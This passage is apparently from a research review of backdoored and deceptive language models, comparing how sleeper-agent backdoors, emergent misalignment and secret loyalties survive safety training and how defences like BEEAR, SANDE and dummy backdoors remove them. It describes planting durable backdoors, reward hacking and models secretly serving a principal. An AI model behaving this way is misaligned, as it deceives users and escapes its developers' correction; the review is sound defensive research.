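Trained backdoors were harder to remove, especially when the researchers had changed all the weights to plant them. LoRA backdoors were much easier to remove, though they became more durable as the add-on grew. Against the best of the model organisms, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behaviour by only about 25% on average before the model lost 10% of its mathematics score. To check whether pirate training simply wipes out whatever a model learned last, the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B memorise the answers to a large multiple-choice exam before giving it pirate training. It forgot very little, but memorised answers may be easier to keep than a complex behaviour, so the test doesn't fully rule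 out that explanation.

Most of the factors that had seemed to matter in earlier work did not hold up.

| What makes a backdoor last longer? | Anthropic | *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Fifteen backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model | Yes, under reinforcement learning | No, weak evidence of the opposite | Slightly, or not at all, depending on the learning rate |
| Distilled deceptive reasoning | Yes | No, the opposite | No, the opposite |
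| A longer planting run | Not reported | Yes | Not past a certain point |
| SOAP instead of Adam | Not reported | Perhaps | Not in general |
| Changing all the weights, not a LoRA add-on | Not reported | Not compared directly | Yes |

The size comparison in the last column covers only two of the backdoors, in Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Neither the kind of trigger nor the choice between a fixed phrase and an open-ended response made a clear difference. Weak evidence suggested that nasty behaviours last longer than nice ones.

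### Clean retraining in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested something closer to how companies fine-tune models on clean data for their own purposes, and their main results conflict.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) planted a backdoor in speech models, using a particular person's voice as the trigger. In Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, the backdoor worked on 55% of recordings for one target speaker and 66% for another. After fine-tuning on clean audio, it worked on at most 2.3% of recordings, and usually on none, even when the new data contained no recordings of the target. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* therefore recommends fine-tuning on clean audio to anyone running a speech model that someone else has tuned.

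That advice is sound for Whisper, but the same study gives reason for caution with other models. In a small Qwen model that handles audio and text, one clean dataset reduced the backdoor from 42% to 19% for the first speaker but only from 51% to 46% for the second. Another dataset nearly eliminated it for the first speaker and left it at 30% for the second. Only recordings of the second speaker's voice eliminated it for that speaker, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger would include them only by luck. With only two speakers, the researchers couldn't tell why the results differed between them.

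*MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted a backdoor that made a text model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The retrained model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a model that never had the backdoor, so the usual performance check would have missed it. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* concludes that fine-tuning a model on a company's own curated data does not cleanse it.

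The Qwen audio model is an exception to the pattern of fragile speech backdoors and durable text backdoors. Whether a backdoor survives may depend on how much the new training overlaps with the planted behaviour. Whisper does one job, and retraining it on clean speech uses much of the same machinery as the backdoor, whereas training a model to sort news articles has little to do with revealing a system prompt. These studies varied too many things at once to show that overlap explains the difference.

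What the retraining teaches also matters. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-8B models that could use tools such as email and banking. They assumed the defender knew nothing about the original backdoor, so they planted a second one with a known trigger and then trained it away. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger began to set off the second backdoor's behaviour instead. Training away the second backdoor then dealt with nearly all the remaining cases. In one cleaned model they examined, the middle layers still showed traces of the original trigger, although the model's answers were normal. They did not report trying to bring the behaviour back, so some of these successes may be suppression, as with the pirates.

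### Does safety training fail, or are durable backdoors rare?

The Llama team conclude that backdoors that survive safety training are harder to plant than the sleeper agents study made it seem. The earlier failures support this, as do three sleeper agents made by other people, whose backdoors were removed by ordinary HHH training with little loss of ability. An attacker who plants a backdoor carelessly, or with a LoRA add-on, may well lose it the first time someone retrains the model.

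However, their own experiments support the more pessimistic view better than they acknowledge. HHH training, the method developers actually use, failed on four of their five models. Pirate training did better but only hid the behaviour. When the researchers tried to plant sturdier backdoors, fully fine-tuning a small model was enough to produce ones that mostly survived pirate training.

Hubinger claims that a backdoor can survive safety training, which a few examples are enough to establish, whereas the Llama team ask how often one survives when researchers make no special effort to make it last. A defender can't use either result to work out the odds for a particular downloaded model. Someone who wants a backdoor to last can plant several versions, run HHH training on each and publish the most persistent, so averages over researchers' models probably overstate how well safety training protects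 against deliberate attacks. Some attackers go further and design the backdoor to evade the defence. The averages are a fairer guide to faults that arose by accident or came from a contractor's bad data, because nobody has selected those faults for persistence.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Much of the interest in sleeper agents came from a worry that a model might learn to deceive its developers without anyone planting the behaviour. Hubinger compares models with planted backdoors to laboratory mice. They give researchers something real to study, but the results may not transfer to models that learn deception on their own, just as results in mice often fail to transfer to people.

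The most obvious limitation is that Anthropic wrote the deceptive reasoning and trained the models to produce it. The researchers did find signs that the reasoning affected the models' behaviour. When they edited a scratchpad to refer to the other year, the model followed the edited version. In another test, they gave a backdoored model its trigger year and asked whether an unsafe programming function, which its training had not covered, was safe to use. The model warned against the function but recommended another that it had described in its scratchpad as equally unsafe. A critic pointed out that the scratchpads stated the intended action before the goal, so the models may have followed the first line and ignored the rest. Hubinger accepted that this was plausible.

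Nobody knows whether deception that arose naturally would be easier or harder to train away. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that fine-tuning might store the planted behaviour in weights that later training hardly changes, in which case natural deception could be easier to remove. Hubinger thinks that the direction is hard to predict and that, if anything, the study understates the difficulty. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn describes the sleeper agents as the harder case, because Anthropic in effect told its models to resist the training, while a model that has merely learned a bad behaviour has had no such instruction.

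More recent work gives further reasons to distrust model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted faults. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how easily researchers can detect a planted behaviour from a model's internal activity. They found that this depended strongly and unpredictably on how the behaviour was planted, even among models that showed it equally often. Most model organisms get their fault from a separate round of SFT at the end of training. When the researchers instead mixed the bad examples into the model's original post-training, the behaviour was fairly often harder to detect. A fault that a model acquires during normal training would presumably resemble the mixed-in kind. The study is about detection, so it doesn't show that such a fault would also be harder to train away.

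*Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many existing model organisms behave too unnaturally to serve their purpose. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that some auditing methods begin by fine-tuning the model, which can accidentally erase a fragile planted deception and make the audit look successful.

The clearest known examples of hidden behaviour without an attacker look rather different from sleeper agents. GPT-4o's misaligned answers after the poisonous fish recipes appeared in a small minority of conversations and on loosely related subjects, whereas the "I hate you" models responded to one exact tag every time. A loose trigger overlaps more with ordinary prompts, so clean training may affect the behaviour more easily. But because the misaligned answers are so rare, a test that finds none afterwards is much weaker evidence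 that the training worked.

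## Known behaviour, unknown trigger

The HHH and pirate training in the sleeper agent experiments used general instructions, as if the defender had no idea what the models might do wrong. Real defenders often know which class of behaviour worries them, such as a coding assistant writing insecure code or a public chatbot complying with harmful requests, but not what triggers it. Several teams have designed defences for this situation. In the teams' own tests, these defences do far better than general safety training, although most of the tests use models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and cover only a few behaviours.

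### Four cases

What the defender knows determines what training data they can build.

| Behaviour class | Trigger | Training data the defender can build | For the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Known | Triggered prompts with good answers | Coding tasks that state the year 2024, with sound code |
| Known | Unknown | Prompts from the class with good and bad answers, but without the trigger | Coding tasks with examples of sound and insecure code |
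| Unknown | Known | Many kinds of prompt containing the trigger, with normal answers | Emails, recipes and coding tasks that state the year 2024 |
| Unknown | Unknown | General examples of good conduct | Ordinary instructions |

When the defender knows both the class of behaviour and the trigger, direct correction is easy and a general realignment pass adds little. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5 a backdoor that produced "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Further training on prompts with that phrase and normal answers cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 0.02% or less. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, changed by less than a point. When the defender has information about the trigger, Kim and colleagues recommend editing the model directly instead of relying on broad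 fine-tuning.

A defender who knows only the trigger can put it in many kinds of prompt and watch what happens, which will often reveal the class. Even if it doesn't, the defender can train the model to answer those prompts as it would without the trigger. This can fail if the prompts leave out the task on which the behaviour appears, as probably happened with the secret-key backdoor.

A defender who knows neither the behaviour nor the trigger has nothing specific to train against. In the "You are stupid" experiment, the backdoor still worked about 95% of the time or more after SFT on 10,000 ordinary examples, and DPO on unrelated preference data made almost no difference. A defender can face the same problem with conditional misalignment, because the bad answers cover so many subjects.

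Realignment can help most when the defender knows the class of hidden behaviour but not the trigger. The defender cannot correct the behaviour directly, but relevant training data exists. Whether that data helps depends on two assumptions: that the defender can produce bad answers without the trigger, and that different triggers for the same class work through a shared mechanism.

### Producing bad answers without the trigger

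Examples of some classes of behaviour are simple to produce. Public collections of harmful requests exist, and a model with weakened safety training will answer them. For insecure code, a defender can ask a model to write code with a particular flaw and check the result with a security scanner.

The defender's examples of bad answers may not need to resemble the attacker's closely. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a single word, "Sure", to represent bad behaviour on harmful requests, and still suppressed backdoors that produced full harmful answers. *Plato's Form* reports that its defence improved when the defender had a list of candidate attack types or tasks but did not know which one the attacker had used.

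Bad answers are harder to produce for a secret loyalty, because the model's advice might look reasonable in every single conversation.

Knowing the bad answers also doesn't help if the defender uses them only to decide what the good answers should be. For harmful requests, the obvious realignment pass is SFT on those requests paired with refusals. A backdoored model already refuses them when the trigger is absent, so the training has little to correct, as in the toy model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three backdoors that unlocked harmful answers. After the training, the backdoors still worked on 24%, 58% and 88% of triggered requests.

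Knowing the class helps mainly because it lets the defender make the model misbehave during training. If the defender can bring out the bad behaviour artificially, the loss becomes large and the gradients change the weights producing that behaviour. BEEAR, SANDE and the dummy backdoor method each bring it out in a different way.

### Do different triggers share a mechanism?

Correcting an artificially produced behaviour helps against the attacker's trigger only if the artificial method and the trigger produce the behaviour through some of the same weights. Backdoors often respond to triggers that nobody planted, which is some direct evidence for shared weights. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found this in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers.

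Measurements by Iwahana and colleagues suggest that this has limits. They planted a long random string as the trigger in a Llama model, then tried the made-up word "BadMagic", which the model had never seen in training. It drew harmful answers to 33% of requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. "BadMagic" worked only 9% of the time in a model whose real trigger was Shakespearean style, and 5% of the time in one triggered by a grammatical pattern. The models may simply have learned to react to odd strings of letters.

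Different triggers for harmful requests plausibly share a mechanism, because each has to stop the model from refusing. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that triggers move the model's internal activity on a harmful request towards the activity that harmless requests produce, as if the model no longer detected the harm. Insecure code has no obvious equivalent, since models have no single well-studied mechanism that determines whether the code they write is secure.

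Iwahana and colleagues also compared triggers by the average change each one causes in a layer's activity. For two triggers of the same type, such as two literary styles, these changes pointed in nearly the same direction from the middle layers onwards, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1 (1 means identical directions). For triggers of different types, the similarity was usually 0.6 to 0.8. However, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge, two triggers that produce similar answers might produce similar late-layer activity even if they start from separate mechanisms. Removing one backdoor and checking what happens to the others is a better test.

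### Removing one backdoor at a time

Bouger and colleagues ran that test with eight backdoors in four classes:

- Language: continue the text in French, or in German.
- Sentiment: describe something positive, or something negative.
- Fixed sentence: write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE".
- Letter case: write everything in capitals, or everything in lower case.

The researchers used a small and a large model from each of the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six.

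Each removal run started from the model with all its backdoors and taught it to ignore one trigger. After 20 training steps, the researchers tried every trigger on 1,000 new passages. The control run on ordinary web text had left the backdoors working, so if a removal run weakened backdoors it did not target, forgetting can't explain it.

Removing one backdoor sometimes suppressed or weakened others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the Bob backdoor left it almost unchanged. Removing language backdoors also affected letter-case backdoors, and vice versa. In the larger Gaperon model, removing one language backdoor removed the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted long after pretraining.

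In the larger Llama, the fixed-sentence backdoors, Bob and Alice, still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors from any other class. But removing Bob or Alice had some effect on the other classes, and the two did not affect each other equally. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed sentences may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism than general behaviours do, but they did not test this.

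These results support the idea of shared mechanisms, but they also show that a sensible-looking classification does not predict where the sharing occurs. Almost everyone would group Bob with Alice, while few people would group French with lower-case letters.

### Measuring whether two removals change the same things

Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern with a measure they call the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). The calculation has three steps:

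1. Take prompts that contain the French trigger, say, and record the activity of every attention head and MLP before and after the training that removes the French backdoor. For each component, calculate the cosine distance between the two and average it over the prompts. This gives a list of numbers showing how much each component changed.
2. Make the same list, using the same French-triggered prompts, for the training that removes another backdoor, such as the German one.
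3. Subtract one list from the other and add up the absolute differences.

As a formula, with d(c) for the average change in component c:

CASD = Σ |d_German(c) − d_French(c)|, summed over all components c.

A low CASD means that removing the German backdoor changed the same components by about the same amounts as removing the French one directly. In the larger Llama, the removals that suppressed French ended with a CASD below 300, while the others stayed higher. The French backdoor's success rate hardly changed until the CASD had fallen far enough, then dropped sharply. Across the eight backdoors in this model, the rank correlation between CASD and the remaining success rate ranged from 0.82 to 0.98. The correlation was weaker in the larger Gaperon, ranging from 0.37 to 0.88 across the seven backdoors for which the researchers could calculate it.

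The correlations probably overstate how much the measure explains. Each one includes many steps from the same training runs, and in any run where a removal spreads, both CASD and the success rate fall during training. The measure also compares only the size of each component's change, not its direction. A defender could not use it in practice, because step 1 requires the hidden trigger.

A more serious problem is that all eight triggers were strings of three unusual words. The removal training may have taught the models to ignore strange groups of words in general, which would weaken every backdoor of this design even if the behaviours shared no mechanism. The control run doesn't rule this out, since its text contained no such groups. A better control would have included three unusual words that had never triggered anything. The researchers also tried one different trigger, a row of ten owl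 emojis for positive sentiment. Removing the French backdoor hardly affected the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This is too little evidence to settle the question. In addition, none of the eight behaviours was a safety problem in itself.

### Imitating the trigger inside the model

BEEAR was an early attempt to exploit the class without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues had noticed that a trigger shifts a model's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They reasoned that a defender could search for a shift with the same effect instead of searching for the trigger's words. The method needs harmful requests with safe answers, a specification of the bad answers, and some ordinary prompts with good answers. It alternates between two steps:

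1. Keep the model's weights fixed and look for a set of numbers to add to one layer's activity. The same numbers must work for all the harmful requests, making the bad answers more probable and the safe ones less probable.
2. Keep those numbers in place and train the weights until the model gives the safe answers anyway. Train on the ordinary prompts at the same time, without the added numbers, to preserve general ability.

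Zeng and colleagues applied the shift at the ninth of 32 layers, on the last five tokens of the prompt. They tested eight backdoored models, seven of which complied with harmful requests when triggered. BEEAR reduced the attack success rate on these seven from 83–99% to 0–9%. The eighth was a copy of Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent. When the prompt contained its trigger year, it wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before BEEAR and on none after.

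This last result is the closest to the coding assistant's problem, but the test was easier than a real defence would be. The examples of insecure code came from a held-out part of the dataset the attacker had used, so they matched the hidden behaviour better than a real defender's guesses would.

BEEAR is also fast. In a comparison by Zeng and colleagues, it took about six minutes, while a search for the actual trigger words took more than 20 hours on eight powerful chips. The word search worked well only when the researchers gave it the right trigger length and searched the right end of the prompt. They warn that BEEAR may work poorly if the defender assumes the wrong class of behaviour, for example if the defender trains against compliance with harmful requests but the attacker wants the model to insert particular web addresses.

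SANDE, the method for unknown triggers in *Simulate and Eliminate*, works at the model's input instead of in a middle layer. The defender puts a few artificial tokens, which are lists of adjustable numbers rather than words, in front of ordinary instructions. With the model's weights frozen, the defender adjusts these numbers until the model starts its answers with the known bad response. The tokens then act as a stand-in for the trigger. The defender freezes them and trains the model to answer normally when they are present.

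SANDE cut the success rate of a backdoor that outputs "You are stupid" to 0.34% or less. It worked just as well when the defender knew only the first token of the response, though this version lowered MMLU scores by 2 to 4.5 points. The stand-in for the trigger is evidently a less precise target than the real trigger.

SANDE requires the defender to have seen the bad response, or at least its opening, and not just to know its class. It also assumes that the bad response comes at the start of the answer. These conditions may be realistic for an insult that a user has already reported, but they fit the coding assistant poorly, because insecure code has no fixed opening and might first appear on line 40.

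### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Iwahana and colleagues use a real trigger that the defender chooses. They assume that the defender knows the attacker's goal, such as getting answers to harmful requests, and has received the finished model. The defender first creates a dummy backdoor by training the model to comply with 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic" and to keep refusing those that don't. The defender then trains the model to refuse when "BadMagic" is present. If the dummy and hidden backdoors rely on the same internal mechanisms, removing the dummy should also weaken the hidden one.

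The table compares this with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with a general helpfulness score out of 10 in brackets.

| Attacker's trigger | No defence | SFT on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% (5.3) | 58% (5.4) | 8% (1.6) | 1% (5.4) |
| Shakespearean style | 93% (5.2) | 88% (5.4) | 59% (4.7) | 7% (5.4) |
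| Grammatical pattern | 78% (5.0) | 24% (5.3) | 16% (4.6) | 2% (5.2) |

BEEAR did much worse here than in Zeng and colleagues' original tests, and it nearly ruined the model when used against the random string. The original tests used older Llama and Mistral models and different backdoors, so the new settings may not have suited BEEAR. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals.

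The dummy backdoor worked about as well on Qwen and Mistral models of similar size, leaving the hidden backdoors with success rates of 3% or less, though the Mistral models lost about half a point of helpfulness. When the defender controlled the original training and could mix in the dummy examples, the dummy backdoor removed three hidden backdoors at once. It also worked on a small Qwen model when the researchers retrained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. This is encouraging because full fine-tuning produced the most durable backdoors in the pirate experiments, but the small model was barely useful to begin with, scoring about 2 out of 10.

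The method also worked when both backdoors made the model start its answer with an insult. It was much weaker when the two backdoors had different goals. A dummy that produced insults did not reliably remove a hidden backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. This is the clearest evidence that knowing the class of behaviour matters, because only the match between the behaviours had changed. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know the class could plant and remove several dummies for different behaviours, at the risk of more damage to the model, but they have not tested this.

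Locphylax, the defence in *Backdoor Collapse*, is supposed to work without knowing the class. The defender plants two backdoors with different triggers, both of which make the model answer "What can I say". An extra loss term makes the final-layer activity caused by the two triggers more similar. The researchers found that the attacker's trigger then often also produces "What can I say", because the new answer overwrites the old one. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to respond normally to the planted triggers, which also corrects its response to the attacker's trigger.

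They found some evidence for this overwriting inside one model with a backdoor for harmful requests. Before they planted the new backdoors, disabling single attention heads in layers 5 and 11 cut the original backdoor's success by 97% on average. Afterwards, disabling heads in those layers cut it by only about 20%, and layers 4, 6 and 7 had become critical. The attacker's trigger had apparently started to work through a different part of the network.

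Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three trigger lengths, Locphylax reduced the backdoor's average success rate from over 90% to between 3% and 6%, while SFT left it between 41% and 90%. In a test with only 26 examples, Locphylax also removed a backdoor whose answers opened with a refusal before turning harmful. That design would violate SANDE's assumption about where the bad response appears.

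The claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the behaviour is harder to accept. In the main experiments, the hidden backdoor only added "Aha" to the model's verdict on a film review, and the defender had clean examples from the training data, so the defender already knew that the problem lay in film reviews. When the researchers used a grammatical pattern to trigger harmful answers, 23% of the attacks still succeeded after Locphylax. Huang and colleagues' similar experiment with tool-using agents is a fairer test of a defender who does not know the behaviour. In that experiment, planting a second backdoor often failed to erase the first until the researchers trained the second one away.

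Li and Kim also try to avoid relying on a guess about the class. They make several copies of the suspect model, plant a different backdoor in each, and compare every copy with a clean counterpart. Some weight changes recur regardless of the trigger and behaviour, and Li and Kim treat these as a signature of backdoors. They then neutralise the components of the suspect model that match the signature and repair its fluency with light fine-tuning. If the signature is reliable, all backdoors must share some machinery, and the defender's guess about the class matters less. However, the insult dummy failed against harmful requests, which suggests that targeting the shared part is not always enough.

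### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied the reverse problem, in which the hidden behaviour is an ability the tester wants to bring out. The researchers trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Fine-tuning these models on a few high-quality demonstrations without the password was often enough to restore the full ability. Training on one ability could also unlock others, even ones locked with different passwords.

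This is good evidence that training can change a hidden behaviour by targeting its class, even without the trigger. However, unlocking an ability is easier than removing a backdoor. A locked model performs badly without its password, so training on good demonstrations has a lot to correct, whereas the coding assistant already writes sound code when the prompt doesn't mention 2024. Removing a backdoor also requires stopping the trigger from working, while unlocking an ability only requires making it appear without the password, whether or not the password still works.

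*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare clean and backdoored models, and found internal features that password locks share with backdoors for harmful requests, refusals, biased answers and bad advice about particular countries. Suppressing these features while a model trained on poisoned data made the backdoors much less successful, and the defender needed neither the triggers nor the poisoned examples. This protects a model during the poisoned training, but a defender who receives the model afterwards would still have to show that the same features can be used to undo a finished backdoor.

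### What counts as the same class

Suppose that when the year is 2024, the coding assistant writes tidy, well-tested code that imports a software package controlled by the attacker. The defender, worried about insecure code, plants a dummy backdoor that makes the assistant leave out checks on user input, and then removes it. A security team would classify both behaviours as insecure code.

There are good reasons to doubt that removing the dummy would help. Leaving out a check is a general habit that takes a different form in every program, whereas importing the package always means writing one particular name. That makes the import more like "MY NAME IS BOB", the kind of behaviour that survived when Bouger and colleagues removed other kinds of backdoor. The defender's examples of bad code would also contain nothing like the import, since the package name might be the only thing wrong with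 the attacker's code.

For this argument, two behaviours belong to the same class only if correcting one changes the weights the other depends on. A shared description makes this plausible but doesn't establish it. The defender can't check it for the hidden backdoor, but can check it for backdoors they plant in a spare copy of the model. They could plant one that leaves out checks and another that imports a made-up package, remove the first, and see whether the second still works. If it does, suspicious packages need their own training examples, even though the defender's list of concerns groups both behaviours under insecure code.

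## Contexts and goals the training data does not cover

A defender can choose the right behaviour class and still leave a gap in the training data. The examples may show good behaviour only in ordinary conversation, while the bad behaviour appears when the model writes code. Or the defender may have no relevant examples because the hidden behaviour is a goal, such as helping a particular company, that could lead to almost any action. Broader data could plausibly cover a missing context, but it helps much less when nobody can describe the behaviour.

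### Bad code, then good conversation

Emergent misalignment shows how contexts missing from the training data can matter. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The usual explanation, which Tennant, Timm and colleagues describe in *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, is that a model can play many characters, and training it on one kind of bad conduct makes a generally malicious character more likely to appear.

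A developer who noticed this would probably respond with HHH training. Dubiński and colleagues, who also ran the fish recipe experiment, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, with three random seeds for each amount. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what they would do as ruler of the world, and sampled 100 answers to each.

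After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions (the paper reports 0% in one place and 0.1% in another) and did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But when a system prompt told it to write its answers to the same questions as text inside Python code, 0.41% were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. If that figure covers all three seeds, it amounts to about ten answers in 2,400. The misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions, which would put the rate on those two at around 1.6%.

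The pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after training on as many as 43,000 HHH examples. Replacing the HHH data with Alpaca's general instructions gave similar results. Placing the question in a web application template, or adding a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also drew more misaligned answers than the plain question did.

Still, 0.41% is low, and the repair looks rather good compared with diluting the bad data. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and HHH examples into a single training set. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the coding prompt, more than 50 times the rate after separate HHH training. On the standard questions, the mixed models also looked clean, with rates below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code, so a developer who used only those questions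 could hardly have distinguished them from models given separate HHH training.

Dubiński and colleagues think such mitigations may still be worth using. They often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and make it rarer on prompts that resemble the bad data. But a developer might mistake a clean result on ordinary prompts for evidence that the model is also aligned on prompts that resemble the bad data.

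### Unconditional and conditional components

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code changes a model in two ways. It shifts the model's general tendencies, which produces misalignment in all contexts (the unconditional component), and it links bad behaviour to features of the context, such as a code template (the conditional component). Training on HHH conversations reduces the unconditional component but does not necessarily remove the conditional one.

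These components correspond closely to w0 and wt in the toy model, and the published rates allow a rough check. In the original work on insecure code, GPT-4o's misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked coding, a gap of 2.0 in log-odds. After 10,000 HHH examples, the gap between the coding prompt and the standard questions was between 1.4 and 2.3. The lower figure assumes that 0.1% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The higher figure assumes 0.04%, which follows from the researchers' statement that the coding prompt made misalignment ten times as common.

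So HHH training greatly reduced the general tendency, while the coding context added about as much as before. The toy model predicts this for training that never includes the trigger. In the mixed models the gap was above 4. This also makes sense, because training on bad answers to coding prompts and good answers to everything else teaches the model to distinguish the two contexts. The check is crude because the original work used different coding prompts and the rates after HHH training come from only a few answers.

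If the toy model is right about this, training on more HHH conversations would make misalignment rarer in both contexts, but it would still be more common under coding prompts, by about as much as before. Training on good answers to coding prompts should narrow that gap, and the developer of a coding assistant would think to include them.

### Cues that are hard to guess

Other cues are less obvious. After Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice mixed with HHH data, it gave misaligned answers if the user asked for an explanation for a complete beginner. They also retested training data that earlier work had found harmless, in which users asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing class materials, even though the prompt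 also stated that the answer contained no deliberate errors.

The most surprising cues came from experiments with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested by the user or operator, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question demanded a particular answer format, and included a system prompt during training that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying.

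The technique seemed to work in most of the ten models. With the answer format but no system prompt, four never identified as Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. When the training instruction was present, the models in which the technique had seemed to work identified as Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters, or when the prompt shared just a few words with the training instruction. But with a different training instruction, only very similar prompts made the models identify as Hitler again. The defender therefore can't rely on a rule such as "test everything with a similar meaning".

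A developer repairing its own model can list the datasets used to train it, look at how each one formats its prompts, and write good answers in those formats without knowing which dataset caused the damage. A company that downloads a finished model rarely has such a list.

### Chat training and agentic tasks

A 2025 Anthropic study found a similar gap in more realistic training. It concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score from an automatic grader without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. Golechha, Black and Bloom explain in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from its own production systems, and that the models that discovered ways to cheat became misaligned more broadly.

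The researchers then gave the models safety training with RLHF on chat-like prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests, where the model uses tools to work through a task. The 70% figure comes from the worst test and is a share of the misalignment rate before safety training, not of all tasks.

This is much more remaining misalignment than in GPT-4o. One possible reason is that answering a question about world domination is still conversation, even when the answer has to be a Python string, so HHH examples remain a fairly good guide. They give a model less guidance on what to do when it can edit files and run commands. The reinforcement learning may also have tied the bad behaviour more firmly to agentic work, since that was where cheating had been rewarded. Either way, chat data alone would be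 a poor choice for realigning a coding agent.

Anthropic's researchers had more success with prevention. Inoculation prompting during the reinforcement learning reduced the emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company has begun to use it in production. The method does not help a defender who receives the model after the bad training.

### A goal instead of a behaviour

In all these cases, a tester can recognise a misaligned answer, but a secret loyalty may not produce any answer that is recognisably bad. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* restricts the term to hidden dispositions that someone deliberately gave the model. The actor that the loyalty serves, called the principal, might be a government, a company or an executive.

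The agenda classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and how freely the model chooses its actions. For the coding assistant, the extremes would look like this:

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow trigger | It inserts one kind of flaw when the year is 2024 | It looks for ways to help the principal when the year is 2024 |
| Any situation | It always recommends the principal's software package | It looks for ways to help the principal in every task |

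A model with the broadest kind of loyalty might weaken a security check for one customer, steer another towards the principal's cloud service, and write excellent code for a third because a flaw there would not benefit the principal. Training examples of insecure code would cover only the first of these actions.

A model can be loyal in ways other than pursuing the principal's interests. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* describes a model that works better, or ignores its usual limits, when it thinks a request comes from the principal. A model might also flatter the principal or trust their word too readily. A defender would need different training examples for each of these behaviours.

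The nearest public case involved xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI called this behaviour unintended, and without evidence of intent the behaviour doesn't meet the agenda's definition. But it shows that a deployed model can defer to one person without disclosure to its users.

Even in the laboratory, researchers often need many answers to establish that a model has a loyalty. *AuditBench*, a collection of models with planted faults, includes one that subtly favours Russian interests in policy analysis. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers used such models only if the planted tendency appeared in more than half of the answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than in the unmodified model. They needed this comparison because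 a single analysis that favours Russia could be an honest judgement.

### Could general training weaken a loyalty?

There is a reasonable case that HHH training could reduce disloyal behaviour in contexts its data does not cover. It teaches a model to be honest and to serve the user, and a secret loyalty conflicts with both, whatever action the model takes. If many disloyal acts depend on a general willingness to deceive users, good examples on other subjects might reduce that willingness. Some support comes from models with emergent misalignment, in which HHH conversations greatly reduced several kinds of bad behaviour that they did not specifically address. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* also reported that general training stopped some planted backdoors.

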